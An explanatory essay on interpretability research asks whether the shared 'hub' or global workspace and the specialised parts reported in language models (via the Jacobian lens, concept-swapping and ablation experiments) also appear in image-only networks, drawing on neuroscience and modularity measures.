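# Do the specialised parts and shared hub found in language models also appear in non-language models?

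## The question and what would count as an answer

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it concerns large language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers have claimed that these models contain specialised parts, which are groups of units that serve one kind of task much more than others. They have also claimed that the models contain a shared hub, a common set of internal representations that many computations write to and read from. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic make a detailed case for the hub in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of word-like representations on which flexible reasoning depends.

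Neither claim obviously requires text. Suppose someone asks a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model has to get from the description to "spider" and from "spider" to eight, so the intermediate result has to be available to the next step. Now suppose a network trained only on photographs is shown a dog half hidden behind a fence. It may have to work out what the animal is, where its outline continues and how far away it is, and identifying it as a dog would help with the outline and the distance. Does the network represent that identification once, in a form that all the later computations can use, or does each computation work it out separately?

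Gurnee and colleagues give a reason for a hub that would apply outside language too, so non-language models might also have one. A common format lets a network write an intermediate result once and use it in many places. But they also list benefits particular to language models, such as chaining steps of reasoning and answering questions about the model's own processing, which would be little help in sorting photographs.

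The answer matters for AI safety because it affects how far to trust tools that read a model's hub as a list of words. If networks can hold shared content that no word matches, such a tool may miss some of the content a model is using, including what a safety check is meant to find.

### Layers, representations and two designs of network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new list to the next layer. Each list is a vector, a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A representation is a pattern in the vector that carries information about something, and researchers usually treat it as a direction in that space. A direction represents "dog" if the vector lies further along it whenever a dog is in view, and if pushing the vector along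 it makes the network behave as though a dog were there. The second condition is needed because a vector can contain information that no later layer uses.

The transformer is the design behind most large language models. It cuts its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token's position. Two operations then alternate. Attention moves information between positions: every position produces a query, a key and a value, the match between one position's query and another's key sets a weight, and the position receives the sum of the values under those weights. A feedforward layer then works on each position separately. Neither operation replaces the vectors. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that if $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors before step $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ for what that step computes,

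$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad \text{and so} \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell(h_\ell).$$

The residual stream is the running vector at each position. Whatever a step adds to it stays there for every later step to read, unless a step in between cancels it.

Every transformer has a residual stream by design, even before training and whatever the data, so the stream alone doesn't count as a hub here. The hub claim is that a limited subset of the stream's directions feeds an unusually wide range of later computations, while most of the rest serve local purposes. Training may or may not produce such a subset.

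Transformers can also process data other than text. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, treats each patch as a position and otherwise works much like a transformer language model, so it is the natural choice for comparison. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, slide small filters across the picture. Early layers pick out edges and textures, and later layers combine these over larger and larger areas. These networks combine information from opposite corners of the picture only after many layers, whereas attention can connect any two patches in one step. Like transformers, many convolutional networks add each layer's result to a running vector, but they change the vector's size several times, so a direction in an early layer has no direct counterpart in a late one.

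### The hub-and-spoke account of meaning

The word "hub" comes from research on how the brain stores concepts. *Where do you know what you know?* (Patterson, Nestor and Rogers, 2007) begins with a patient, Mr M, whose wife was driving him through the countryside. He could remind her where to turn on a route they had not travelled recently, but he pointed at the sheep in a field and asked her what they were. Mr M had semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys a person's knowledge of what things are. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) explains that this happens as the front parts of both temporal lobes waste away, and that patients lose more than vocabulary. For example, a patient may fail to name an orange and also fail to peel it before eating it.

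On the hub-and-spoke account, brain areas for sight, sound, touch, smell and so on (the spokes) each store their own features of a thing, and a hub in the anterior temporal lobes binds them together. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the need for the hub with a pear, which is shaped more like a lightbulb than like an orange. The brain comes to treat it as a fruit only by combining its shape with its taste, smell and feel. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* gives the example of the flute and the violin, which are both musical instruments but share few surface features. The hub also lets a person go from one sense to another, for instance from the name of a flute to its sound.

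Jackson and colleagues also describe simulations in which this arrangement performed better than the alternatives. They built recurrent networks (networks whose later layers feed back into earlier ones) in seven architectures, with equal numbers of units and weights, and trained them to link the features of objects across three artificial senses. Some had only separate processing for each sense, some had hubs joining pairs of senses, and some had one hub joining all three. Networks with just the single shared hub learned the underlying concepts best. Adding pairwise hubs made learning worse, because information could then pass between senses without going through the shared hub.

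Those networks received no words as input, so a hub can be useful without language. It is less clear how far this applies to a model of photographs. The researchers wired the hub in by hand, so the result shows that a hub helps but doesn't show that training will produce one in a network without that wiring. The networks also had three senses to connect. A network that takes only pictures as input has one spoke, and the hub-and-spoke account makes no obvious prediction about it.

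The same gap appears in the best-known transfer of the idea to AI. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, replaced the senses with types of data, such as English, Chinese, computer code and images. Let $M(x)$ be a model's internal vector for an input $x$. Let $a$ and $b$ be inputs of two different types that mean the same thing, and $u$ an unrelated input of the same type as $b$. Their test for a hub is whether

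$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(a), M(b)\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(a), M(u)\big),$$

where sim measures how closely two vectors point the same way. A Chinese sentence should land nearer to its English translation than to some other English sentence. For a network with only one type of input the test has no $b$ to compare with, so it needs some substitute, such as two very different pictures of the same thing.

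### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, started as an account of consciousness. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) recounts that he took inspiration from AI research on cognitive architectures. The theory is usually pictured as a theatre. In the version in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), pieces of information compete for a small lit stage, and whatever wins the stage becomes available to all the brain's specialised modules, which sit in the audience.

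Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later turned this into a claim about neurons. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) describe a network of cells with long fibres that amplifies one representation and shares it across the cortex. These cells are densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. They name two signatures of this network, ignition and limited capacity. In ignition, activity jumps abruptly into a sustained, widespread state about a quarter of a second after a stimulus strong enough to notice, while a weaker stimulus sets off a local wave that dies away. Limited capacity is why people absorbed in one task can fail to see someone in a gorilla suit.

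People have long disputed whether holding information in a shared hub is the same as having an experience, but one can test how a network shares information without taking a side.

The semantic hub and the workspace are both shared and central, but they hold different things. The semantic hub stores lasting knowledge, such as what an orange is, even when nobody is thinking about oranges. The workspace holds whatever is currently selected, until something else replaces it. A network with a common format for meaning, but no limit on how much it carries at once and no competition for entry, would fit Patterson and colleagues' account of the hub but not Baars's account of the workspace.

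### Four conditions, and how they come apart

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, broke the workspace theory into conditions that one can check in a machine. With the short names that some of the same researchers gave them in 2026, they are:

1. Modules: the system has several specialised subsystems that can work in parallel.
2. Bottleneck: these subsystems feed a workspace with less capacity than they have between them, so an attention mechanism has to select what gets in.
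3. Global broadcast: whatever is in the workspace is available to every module, including the modules that process the input.
4. Selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace already holds, which allows the system to call on one module after another in a complex task.

"Module" has a fairly weak sense here. Butlin and colleagues do not require a module to be isolated from the rest of the network, or to have a job that designers assigned before training.

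A network can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a network with separate branches for colour, shape and motion, all feeding a narrow layer that drives a classifier, has modules and a bottleneck. It has no broadcast, because nothing flows back to the branches. Butlin and colleagues find roughly this in Perceiver IO, which can take in images, video, text and game data through separate encoders that feed one small internal space. On any given run, only one output module acts on that space, and the input encoders generally receive nothing from it. A system that Goyal and others published in 2022 has something like a hub but no clear specialised parts. Its components competed to write to a shared space whose contents then went to all of them. But the components handled tokens in a sequence or parts of an image, and all contributed in similar ways to a single task, so Butlin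 and colleagues doubt that they count as specialised. Evidence for a hub therefore cannot replace evidence for specialised parts, or vice versa.

It is harder to say whether ordinary transformers have a workspace. The residual stream is arguably one, with the attention and feedforward layers as its modules. Butlin and colleagues raised two objections to this in 2023. First, the stream is as wide as the system's input, so it is questionable whether it forms a bottleneck. Second, information only moves forward, so nothing that a module in one layer writes to the stream comes back to it, and a module spanning many layers isn't separate from the stream. Neither objection depends on the model processing text, so on this strict reading vision transformers and language models both fail, which leaves no workspace to compare.

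A looser reading treats later layers as the receivers of a broadcast. Dehaene and Naccache are open to this reading, and suggest that depth in a transformer may partly play the role that time plays in the brain. They add that a language model has a kind of loop, because each token it outputs is fed back to it as input. Here the type of model does matter, since a network that turns a picture into a vector in a single pass has no such loop.

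A reading that is too loose is also unhelpful. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* cites a network of two peripheral neurons joined to a small recurrent workspace that already satisfies the theory's functional criteria. If a network that small qualifies, finding "a workspace" in a large vision model would tell us very little. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, in their part of the 2026 commentary, offer a more useful scale with three levels. The lowest is a privileged set, in which some representations are available for many uses, perhaps each by its own mechanism. The next is a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms govern what enters and what effects it has. The highest is the full workspace, with modules and broadcast.

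For an image-only network, a good answer would be a matter of degree and would rest on controlled comparisons. To show a hub, a researcher would have to change one representation and find that several different abilities change to match, while equally large changes in other directions have much less effect. To show a specialised part, the researcher would have to remove a group of units and find that one kind of task suffers far more than the rest. A network could show either result without the other.

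### Which models can settle the matter

"Non-language model" is a loose term, and the systems it covers differ in how much language went into them.

Image-only models learn without any text, some by filling in hidden patches of a picture and others by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same picture. Models trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins belong in the same group, since their data contain no human language. Image classifiers are a borderline case because people chose their categories, even though a classifier may never receive a word as input. The categories in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, come from WordNet, a database of English words, so the network learns some of the way English divides up the world from its labels.

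Image–text models learn from pictures with captions. In the best known, OpenAI's CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Captions therefore shape the image encoder's weights, though it is easy to mistake for an image-only model because it can run by itself and produces no words.

Language models that take images as input and answer in words are commonly built from text models, as Wu and colleagues note. For example, Butlin and colleagues describe how Google's researchers made PaLM-E by further training PaLM, a finished language model, to accept images mixed in with text. If a hub appears when such a model processes a photograph, the most likely explanation is that the hub formed during text training and the model later learned to map images into it.

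Only models trained on images alone can show that a hub doesn't need language to form, because their hubs could not have come from text. One clear case would be enough. A clear hub in CLIP or PaLM-E would not show this, because it might not have formed without the captions or text used in training, but these models can still show whether pictures and words share a hub. Failing to find a hub in an image-only model would be much weaker evidence that language is necessary, because these models also tend to be smaller than language models and to have simpler tasks, and either difference could explain the absence.

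## The shared hub found in language models

Looking for the hub in a non-language model, such as a model of photographs, requires a precise description of the hub in language models. Most of that description comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who worked mainly with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They started with one property of a workspace, that its owner can put the contents into words, and built a tool to find the directions in a model that have this property. Then they checked whether those directions also serve a workspace's other functions.

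### How the J-lens turns an internal state into words

The tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Take the residual stream's vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ of some text, and nudge it by a small vector $\delta$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final layer's vector at position $t$ and at later positions $t'$. For a small enough nudge, the shift is roughly a matrix times the nudge:

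$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

This matrix is the Jacobian. Each entry is a slope: the change in one coordinate of the final vector relative to a small increase in one coordinate of the earlier vector.

The Jacobian for a single text mixes a general tendency with a local one. A representation of "spider" makes the model somewhat more likely to produce the word "spider" in almost any text. In one particular text it may also make "eight" more likely, because that text happens to ask about legs. Gurnee and colleagues want only the general tendency, so they average over positions and over a thousand texts that resemble the model's training data:

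$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

A made-up example shows what the averaging does. Suppose the vectors have just two coordinates. The first pushes the model towards the word "yes" and the second towards the word "spider". One text asks whether the animal in a story spins webs, so adding some "spider" raises "yes" as well. Another text asks whether the animal is an insect, and there adding "spider" lowers "yes". Let the Jacobians be

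$$A_{\text{webs}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{insect}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12\big(A_{\text{webs}}+A_{\text{insect}}\big)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of "spider", the vector $(0,1)$, becomes $(3,1)$ in the text about webs and $(-3,1)$ in the text about insects. The average is $(0,1)$, because the effects on "yes" cancel while the effect on "spider" is the same in both texts. This cancellation depends on the mix of texts. If three texts in four resembled the one about webs, the average would turn $(0,1)$ into $(1.5,1)$, and the lens would decode a representation of a spider as "yes". Real texts don't seem to need careful selection. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited, points out that ten texts give almost as good a lens as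 a thousand.

The last step produces words. A language model ends with a fixed matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and converts the final vector into a score for each token. The J-lens leaves out all the layers between $\ell$ and the end, and puts $J_\ell$ in their place:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words form a short list. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, a direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one token.

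An older method, the logit lens, uses the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, which treats the middle layers as having the same coordinates as the output. It agrees with the J-lens in the last several layers and gets worse further back. The tuned lens trains a matrix to predict the model's eventual output from the middle state, and it tends to show the final answer when the researcher wants to see the intermediate steps. Nanda explains that this training picks up everything correlated with the present state, including things that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a Jacobian measures only how a tiny change to that state would affect the output.

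A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted mixtures of J-lens vectors may be able to produce any state. The J-space is therefore limited to mixtures of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative amounts. To find the J-space part of a state, the researchers search for the permitted mixture closest to it and count the remainder as outside the J-space.

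The method identifies the hub through the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for instance, has no single token, so it shows up as "prompt" and "injection". Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long therefore distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, the model's real workspace if it has one. The W-space might hold a single representation of dogs where the vocabulary has "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", or separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space would then match only part of the W-space. A vision model that produces no words has no $W_U$, so anyone applying the method to it has to choose another output.

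### Changing what the hub holds

Reading words off a state doesn't prove that the model uses them, so most of the experiments exchange one concept for another. Put the J-lens vectors of the old and the new concept side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ recovers how much of each the state contains, as a pair of numbers $c = V^{+}h$. If $\sigma(c)$ is the same pair in reverse order, the edited state is

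$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

A state that had five units of "soccer" and one of "rugby" now has one of "soccer" and five of "rugby". The part of the state at right angles to both vectors does not change.

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It answered "Soccer" before the exchange and "Rugby" after it. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the lens selects directions that lead to words. For a harder test, the researchers obtained vectors without the lens, by recording the model's state just before it responded to a request to talk about a concept and subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Exchanging the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers in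 59% of trials. Exchanging the remainders did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers locked the relevant J-space coordinates to keep the concept from re-entering J-space. Most of what the model encodes about a concept apparently doesn't help it name that concept.

The model can also keep something in the J-space when instructed to. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about an old painting, "orange" topped the lens's list in the middle layers. When it was told to work out $3^2-2$ while copying the same sentence, the list showed "nine" and then, some layers later, "seven". A concept entered the J-space less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to think about it, but more often than when it was given no instruction. People have similar difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear.

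Silent reasoning is a stricter requirement. One of the paper's examples is the question about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word, and replacing it with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept made the matching new answer rank first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and in 54% on Haiku 4.5. Planning works in a similar way. The model was about to end a couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced the planned rhyme "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

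A less interesting possible explanation for the spider result is that the vector for "spider" contains a little of "8", so the edit inserts the new answer directly. If so, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but in Sonnet 4.5 swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda and two junior researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. For example, "Paris" may be roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, in which case the model can add the two without an intermediate step.

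The experiment closest to the definition of a hub tests whether different computations read the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts about the capital, language and continent of France and made the same edit in each, replacing the vector for "France" with the one for "China". The model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 relations covering countries, months, animals and numbers, such edits produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. So several computations can use the same vector, but nearly half the edits failed even at double strength. Most failures came where the J-space held little of the concept before the edit, and edits to number words failed especially often. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or its format for them may not match the vectors for number tokens.

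Many computations bypass the J-space, which distinguishes it from a transformer's residual stream. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence planted in the middle. The separation was even clearer when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains. No numbers appeared in the J-space during this task, and an edit that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count itself, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46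 to 65.

A broader version of this test removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and performance on translation, summarising and sonnet-writing fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice exam questions, sentiment classification and grammar judgements barely fell. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. Many vision models learn to do little besides classify, and if a language model can classify text without its hub, a network trained only to classify pictures may have little need for one.

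### Where the hub sits and how much fits in it

The J-space acts as a hub only in part of the network. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, Gurnee and colleagues place the workspace between about 38 and 92. Below that range, the J-lens's lists look like noise. Within it, the same concepts stay near the top from one word to the next, and above it, the lists turn into predictions of the word the model is about to output. Several statistics change at about the same two depths, but they all come from the J-lens, which relates each layer to the final layer and might work badly far from it.

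One experiment located the lower boundary without relying on the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names,

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A,$$

and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". As they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, they measured how far the model's state had moved from the one for pure $B$ to the one for pure $A$. In the early layers it moved smoothly with the blend. From around layer 38 it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. At the most ambiguous blend, the states for different sentences fell into two groups, one for each country.

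This looks like the ignition that researchers have recorded in brains. Dehaene and Naccache had complained that ignition was missing from a draft of the paper, and had suggested presenting a stimulus at graded strengths. They accept that the blending experiment shows a quick all-or-none transition. It is less clear that contents compete for entry, as the theory requires. The model could represent two concepts at once, and its performance fell only moderately when it had to keep a concept active while doing arithmetic. The jump also appears in the model's whole state, not only in the J-space part. Any network that has to choose one category might show the same jump, so a vision model could pass this test without having a hub.

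The researchers estimated capacity by adding J-lens vectors to a reconstruction of each state until another vector improved it no more than a random direction would. The median was around 25 vectors throughout the band. That many J-lens vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

A single idea can account for several of the 25 vectors. After the single word "shark", the lens's list already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were present at any moment across the whole band, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 words in that category appeared after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet reached. When a list switched from animals to colours, most of the animals disappeared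 after one colour. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the J-space may hold a single context rather than dozens of separate items, which would bring it closer to the three or four slots usually attributed to human working memory. Butlin and his co-authors worry that the count could instead be too low, because it misses any concept without a token. The number 25 is therefore a poor target when testing other kinds of model, and a comparison with random directions transfers better.

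### Is it one hub?

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of broadcast in the model's weights. They fed single directions into the next feedforward layer and compared the size of the layer's output with its size for random directions. For J-lens vectors, the ratio was near 1 below the workspace band, rose to about 10 inside it and fell in the final layers. For the output directions of individual feedforward units, it stayed near 1 throughout.

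Attention layers consist of several heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. The researchers scored every head in the band on how strongly and faithfully it copies J-lens vectors, called the top 1% broadcast heads, and switched them off. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the lens's list remained, compared with 86% when they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers. The model's choice of next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The effect on reports of inserted concepts was much larger. In one test, the researchers planted a concept in the model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the right concept in 54% of trials with the broadcast heads on and in 9% with them off.

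Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are not sure how much to make of this. The J-lens selects directions that have a large effect on the output, so they would not be surprised if those directions also had large effects inside the model, each perhaps through a different pathway. The J-lens paper partly addresses this concern with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's states down into recurring directions without reference to output words. Among the directions it found, those most aligned with the J-space were amplified most, and the least aligned half were amplified about as much as random directions. In some layers, the best-aligned directions were amplified more than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the real hub. But sorting directions by their alignment with the J-space partly reintroduces the selection for large effects on the output.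 A more direct control would compare J-lens vectors with other directions that change the output just as strongly.

The objection bears on whether the J-space is a privileged stream or only a privileged set. If some directions served arithmetic and others served creative writing, with little influence on each other, the J-lens would find both, since both lead to words, and the result would look like one hub. Butlin and his co-authors see some evidence of unity, because capacity is limited and earlier contents shape later ones. For example, when Opus 4.5 worked out $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. They consider the evidence from the broadcast heads inconclusive, because the scores are averages and each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space. They think the paper gives strong evidence for a privileged set but only suggestive evidence for a stream. The same doubt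 would apply to matching results from a vision model.

The best outside check so far is the replication on Qwen. Nanda and his collaborators built a lens from 25 short texts and reproduced the main pattern, with weaker results. Swapping concepts had a small positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The workspace band was present but less tidy, and looked like two or three overlapping bands. The finding that the model works in one language through another replicated well. The rhyming and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks may be due to mistakes on his side or a weaker model. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but is less convinced of the finer claims about its structure.

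His reason for expecting such a memory, like Gurnee and colleagues' case for a common format, does not depend on words. On reading "Michael Jordan", a language model retrieves basketball, Chicago and much else before it is clear which of these facts will be needed. Any of several later computations may use "basketball", and other players should trigger the same computations. It is therefore useful to store the concept as the same direction each time, though this would be unnecessary if only one circuit ever read it.

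The replication also found something new in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Several tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the J-space when the model read puns, crossword clues or a line that might or might not be verse. Pushing the model's state away from the directions for these tokens made it recognise puns less often. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations but no single token that would reveal them. If he is right, what a J-lens can detect depends partly on which tokens are in the model's vocabulary.

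### One format for several kinds of data

Almost all of this concerns text. Wu and colleagues had already looked at a wider range of inputs, using their similarity test for matching and unrelated pairs. They also made a second prediction. If one kind of data dominates a model's training, the shared space should lie closest to that kind. For a model trained mostly on English and reading an input $x$ in Chinese, this means

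$$\mathrm{sim}\big(M(x),\,e_{\text{English}}\big) > \mathrm{sim}\big(M(x),\,e_{\text{Chinese}}\big),$$

where $e_{\text{English}}$ and $e_{\text{Chinese}}$ are the output vectors for the next word in each language. They checked this with the logit lens.

In all four models tested on 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. When Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its middle layers were closer to the English for the next word than to the Chinese, and only the last layers were closer to the Chinese. Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse, with middle layers closer to Chinese when it processed English text. BLOOM, whose training data mixed languages more evenly, had a shared space with no clear dominant language. The lean towards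 English therefore reflects a model's training data, and a shared space can exist without it.

Sums and computer code gave similar results. The vector for "5+3" was closer to the vector for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with other values, although the two share no symbols. After a comma in a Python list, the vectors in Llama-2's middle layers were close to the one for the English word "and". The researchers also compared sentences with logical notation that records who did what to whom. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the same words but changed the event. The correct version was still closer to the sentence, except in BLOOM, which did little better than chance.

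For pictures, they used LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that take both images and text. On 1,000 captioned photographs, each picture's vector was closer to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. Both models were trained only to predict what comes next, so unlike CLIP's training, theirs did not directly reward this similarity. They also gave LLaVA plain red, green, blue or black images. In the middle layers, the word in the whole vocabulary nearest to an image patch's state was the correct colour name up to about a fifth of the time. For sound, they used 1,000 ten-second clips with SALMONN, a model that takes audio and text. Clips and their labels, such as "duck quacking", again had more similar vectors than mismatched pairs, mainly in the middle layers.

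Similar vectors could be a by-product that the model never uses, so Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the model's internal states. Adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3's states changed the sentiment of its Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using the Spanish or Chinese equivalents did. In arithmetic, they steered the model to write a number that was one too small, and in over 90% of cases at the best setting it then added the missing 1, completing "4=1+" as "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3". Using the words "start" and "end", they got Llama-2 to call a Python function with two arguments instead of one in up to 67% of cases.

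They gave Chameleon an image containing two colours, replaced the states for one colour's patches with the output vector for the name of a different colour, and asked what colour it was. They left the other colour's patches unchanged to check that the edit did not simply make the model output the inserted word. In SALMONN, they used English animal names to shift its answers about whether a sound came from a mammal. They report that the edits reliably changed the answers in the intended direction.

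These experiments show a shared format that works across kinds of data, which the Anthropic paper mostly doesn't test. They don't show limited capacity or selection, and they may concern a different part of the model's state. Wu and colleagues compared whole vectors, but the J-space accounts for a small fraction of the variance, so two inputs could have similar vectors because of content mostly outside it. Every model in the study had also learned from text, so the results don't show whether such a format can form without text.

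Integrated information decomposition, a method for working out how several parts of a system share information, needs neither words nor matching pairs. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study by Urbina-Rodríguez and others that applied it to language models. Two parts are redundant if each carries the same information, and synergistic if the information exists only in their combination. For example, you can't tell whether two tossed coins match by looking at only one of them. The study found a "synergistic core" in the models' middle layers, between more redundant early and late layers, and linked it to global workspace theory. The core's location fits the workspace band. But parts can carry information jointly without sending it anywhere else, so this finding supports a hub less directly than the editing experiments do.

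### Loops and modules

Even a hub that passed all these tests would differ from the one neuroscientists describe. Circuits in the brain form loops that can keep a thought going with no new input. Dehaene and Naccache regard the lack of such loops in language models as a key difference, though they allow that depth may partly substitute for time. Gurnee and colleagues point out that attention can fetch earlier states, which reduces the need for the J-space to sustain its contents. One early result suggests that the J-space still helps carry information across intervening words. At the neuroscientists' suggestion, Anthropic's researchers built sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start meant "river" at the end. Removing the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequences when other words came between the two, but not when the two were adjacent.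 This test has no obvious counterpart for an image encoder that makes one pass over a picture, because there are no later words to carry anything forward to.

It is also unclear whether the model has separate specialists for the J-space to connect. The paper states that it does not provide evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules. It doesn't rule them out either, since its experiments compare the J-space with everything else taken together. The model can break lines and continue a Spanish passage without the hub, but the circuitry for either task could be spread across the whole network and overlap with other functions. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think that language models may be made of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees, in which case it isn't clear what broadcasting to every module would mean.

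## Testing for specialised parts

Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model can do many things without its hub, but they did not establish whether separate modules do those things. To find out, researchers have to search for the specialised parts directly. A part might be a group of neurons, a set of weights or a set of directions in the network's activity, and each needs a different test. The same network can look modular on one test and not on another, so researchers can compare a language model with an image model only if both have been given the same test.

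### Clustering the weights

One approach needs no data, just the trained weights. It treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node and each weight is an edge, with the weight's absolute value as the edge's strength. If the network contains modules, the graph should divide into groups of neurons with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. For convolutional networks, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats each filter's output as one node and sums the absolute weights between two nodes to get the strength of their edge.

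A standard score for a grouping is its modularity, $Q$. Suppose the graph has $m$ edges. For each group $c$, let $L_c$ be the number of edges inside the group and $d_c$ the number of edge ends attached to its nodes. Then

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term is the share of all edges that lie inside the group. The second is the share that one would expect there after joining the same edge ends at random. Take two triangles with a single edge between them, which makes seven edges. Each triangle has three edges inside it and seven edge ends, because two of its corners have two edges and the third has three. So

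$$Q=2\left[\frac{3}{7}-\left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right]=\frac{5}{14}\approx 0.36.$$

Putting all six corners into one group gives 0. Moving one end of the connecting edge into the other triangle's group gives 0.12.

Filan and colleagues (2020), in *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, used a related score, the normalised cut or n-cut. It divides the strength of the edges leaving each group by the strength of all the edge ends in that group, then adds the results. In the two triangles, one of each group's seven edge ends belongs to the connecting edge, so the n-cut is $1/7+1/7\approx 0.29$. A lower n-cut means a more modular graph. They found that networks were surprisingly modular after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights.

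A network could get a low n-cut just because it has a few large weights and many near zero. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) therefore compares each trained network with 50 copies that have the same weights shuffled within each layer. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its copies, the difference comes from how its weights are arranged.

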